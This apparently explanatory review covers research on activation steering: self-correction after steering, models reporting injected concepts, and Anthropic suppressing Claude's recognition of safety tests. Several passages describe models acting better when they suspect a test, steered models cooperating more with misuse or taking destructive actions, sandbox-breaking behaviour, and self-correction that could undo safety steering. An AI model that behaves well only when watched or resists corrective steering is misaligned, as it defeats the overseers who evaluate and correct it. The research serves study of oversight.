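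The model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or simply because it detects a mistake in its own off-topic text. To test the second explanation, McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B continue the beginnings of steered, off-topic responses.

| Condition | Responses with a restart | Restarts that raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Steered throughout | 2–3% | about 50% |
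| Unsteered, after 500 off-topic characters | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 | 11.9% | about 95% |

The unsteered model had no disturbance to detect, so off-topic text alone can cause a restart. The steered model may restart for a different reason, but its restarts can be explained without assuming that it monitors its own activations. The steered rate in the table is lower than the main 7.4% partly because the test needed long off-topic passages, which excluded prompts where the model had corrected itself early. The difference in success shows that steering makes it much harder to write a good answer after a restart.

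It is less clear how the steered model stays on topic after a restart, since the same vector keeps pushing it off topic. The corrected text may keep it there, because each new word depends on the words before it. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 corrected responses. Steered text scored 8.7 with no on-topic opening and 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5, so on-topic text accounted for about half of the improvement.

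McKenzie and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be more useful context than a generic passage because it identifies what went wrong. Restarting may also activate internal processes that resist the steering, or the model may use the disturbance as information about what to avoid. Selection could also account for some of the difference, since the study counts a response as corrected only if its final attempt improved, but the continuations of the generic passages didn't have to meet that condition. Generating fresh continuations from just after each restart phrase would show how much selection matters.

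Some evidence suggests that particular internal features contribute to self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 that responded differently when answers were paired with the wrong questions. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing similar features chosen at random gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new questions, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but this was a drop from only about 12 corrections to 9. About half of the features were no more active during off-topic text than during on-topic text, so they don't form a simple detector of off-topic text. They could also help the model read its own text, so the test doesn't show that the model senses the steering directly.

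### Asking or training a model to correct itself

McKenzie and colleagues told the models to stop and return to the topic if they noticed themselves drifting. In Llama 3.3 70B, this instruction raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded with or without it. The instruction had a larger effect on larger models, although this could simply reflect how readily they follow an instruction to write restart phrases.

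Training had a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented responses that went off topic, acknowledged the mistake and then gave the right answer. They trained it only on the recovery, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the proportion of restarts that succeeded stayed flat, even though the model had practised the right answers to the same 38 questions used in the test. Training it while the steering was active might work better, but they didn't try this.

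Self-correction could protect a model if an attacker steers it towards harmful replies. It could also undo steering that a developer uses to make replies more honest or safer, because the model cannot distinguish beneficial steering from harmful steering. Both possibilities are extrapolations, since McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards irrelevant topics, such as body positions, and did not test steering towards harm or honesty. They also excluded abstract directions because models are poor at detecting them as abnormal, and many safety-related directions are probably abstract.

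### Reporting an injected concept

Restarts come after the model has written something wrong. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can report an intervention before its text reveals it. He told Anthropic's Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a word, he took the model's activation on a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He counted a report only if the model first said that it noticed something and then named the concept correctly.

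At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement is a less likely explanation. But the result depends heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept. Ordinary steering comes with no such explanation, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to it.

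One failure resembles the restarts in Llama. When Lindsey injected a vector for amphitheatres into a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, mentioned amphitheatres, then remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Lindsey doesn't count such cases because the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Other models may contain information about an injection that doesn't appear in their answers. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found signs of injected concepts in the residual stream of a 32B Qwen model that normally denied any injection. The signal weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

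A model may name an injected concept without having noticed the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that adding a "bread" direction in a late layer will naturally make a model write "bread". Yes/no answers can also mislead, since *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites work in which injections made models more likely to say "yes". To avoid this, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injects the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, asks which injection is stronger, and then swaps the strengths, so a model that merely tends to agree would be right half the time.

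Even accurate detection may not amount to much self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether the model represents its own internal state or only reacts to something irregular. *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) shows that a model can easily mistake the source of a concept. In a model that accepts images as well as text, information from the picture suppressed correct reports of an injected concept. When the researchers blanked out the picture's content from layer 5 or 15 onwards, the model reported the concept correctly in about 33% of trials. When they blanked it out only from layer 25 or later, correct reports fell below 3%, and in 69–77% of trials the model said that the concept was visible in the picture.

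### Noticing without resisting

*Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that fine-tuning models to report injected concepts made them more susceptible to steering. The researchers tested whether steering could make the models give a particular wrong answer to factual questions. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Model | Injections detected, before | After | Wrong answer produced, before | After |
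|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

All five models became easier to steer after training, but noticing the steering probably wasn't the cause. Under strong steering, the original models often produced nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. Training also harmed the models' unsteered behavior. Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Rivera and Africa trained the models only to report steering, and their result shows that a model can do this without resisting it.

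The trained models didn't detect every kind of steering either. The Gemma detector detected 89% of vectors built like those in its training, but only 1% of those built from a first principal component, even though all the vectors had the same length. An operator can't assume a model that detects one kind of vector will detect another.

### Anthropic's steering of its own models

The largest models outside researchers can steer are open ones, so evidence about leading commercial models comes mainly from their developers. Since late 2025, Anthropic has steered new Claude models during safety tests to suppress internal signs that they recognise a test. If a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested, suppressing that recognition should make its behaviour worse.

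*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how features related to evaluations became more active during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, and how steering against them, as Anthropic did, sometimes made misaligned responses more common. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a similar result from February 2026, in which steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic notes that recognising a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that recognition could remove a safeguard that would also work in real use, making the steered model look worse than the one people get.

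In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's report, the model's cooperation with misuse rose again, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. In other tests, summarised in *White-Box Interpretability*, steering towards positive emotions made Mythos Preview deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering can therefore still change how very capable models behave.

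None of these results measures resistance. A small change in behaviour could mean that recognising the test mattered little, that the vector was too weak, or that the model compensated for it. The Opus 4.6 tests give some reason to suspect a weak vector, because steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had less effect on unspoken signs of awareness. Recognising a test is also different from noticing the steering. Telling these explanations apart has become more pressing with Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

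In June 2026, Anthropic also announced that it would sometimes steer Claude Fable 5 in ordinary use, without telling the user, to keep it from helping develop frontier models. According to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after strong criticism, and such requests now go visibly to an older model. If Anthropic had kept the policy of hidden steering, a sudden restart in the middle of a reply could have alerted the user.
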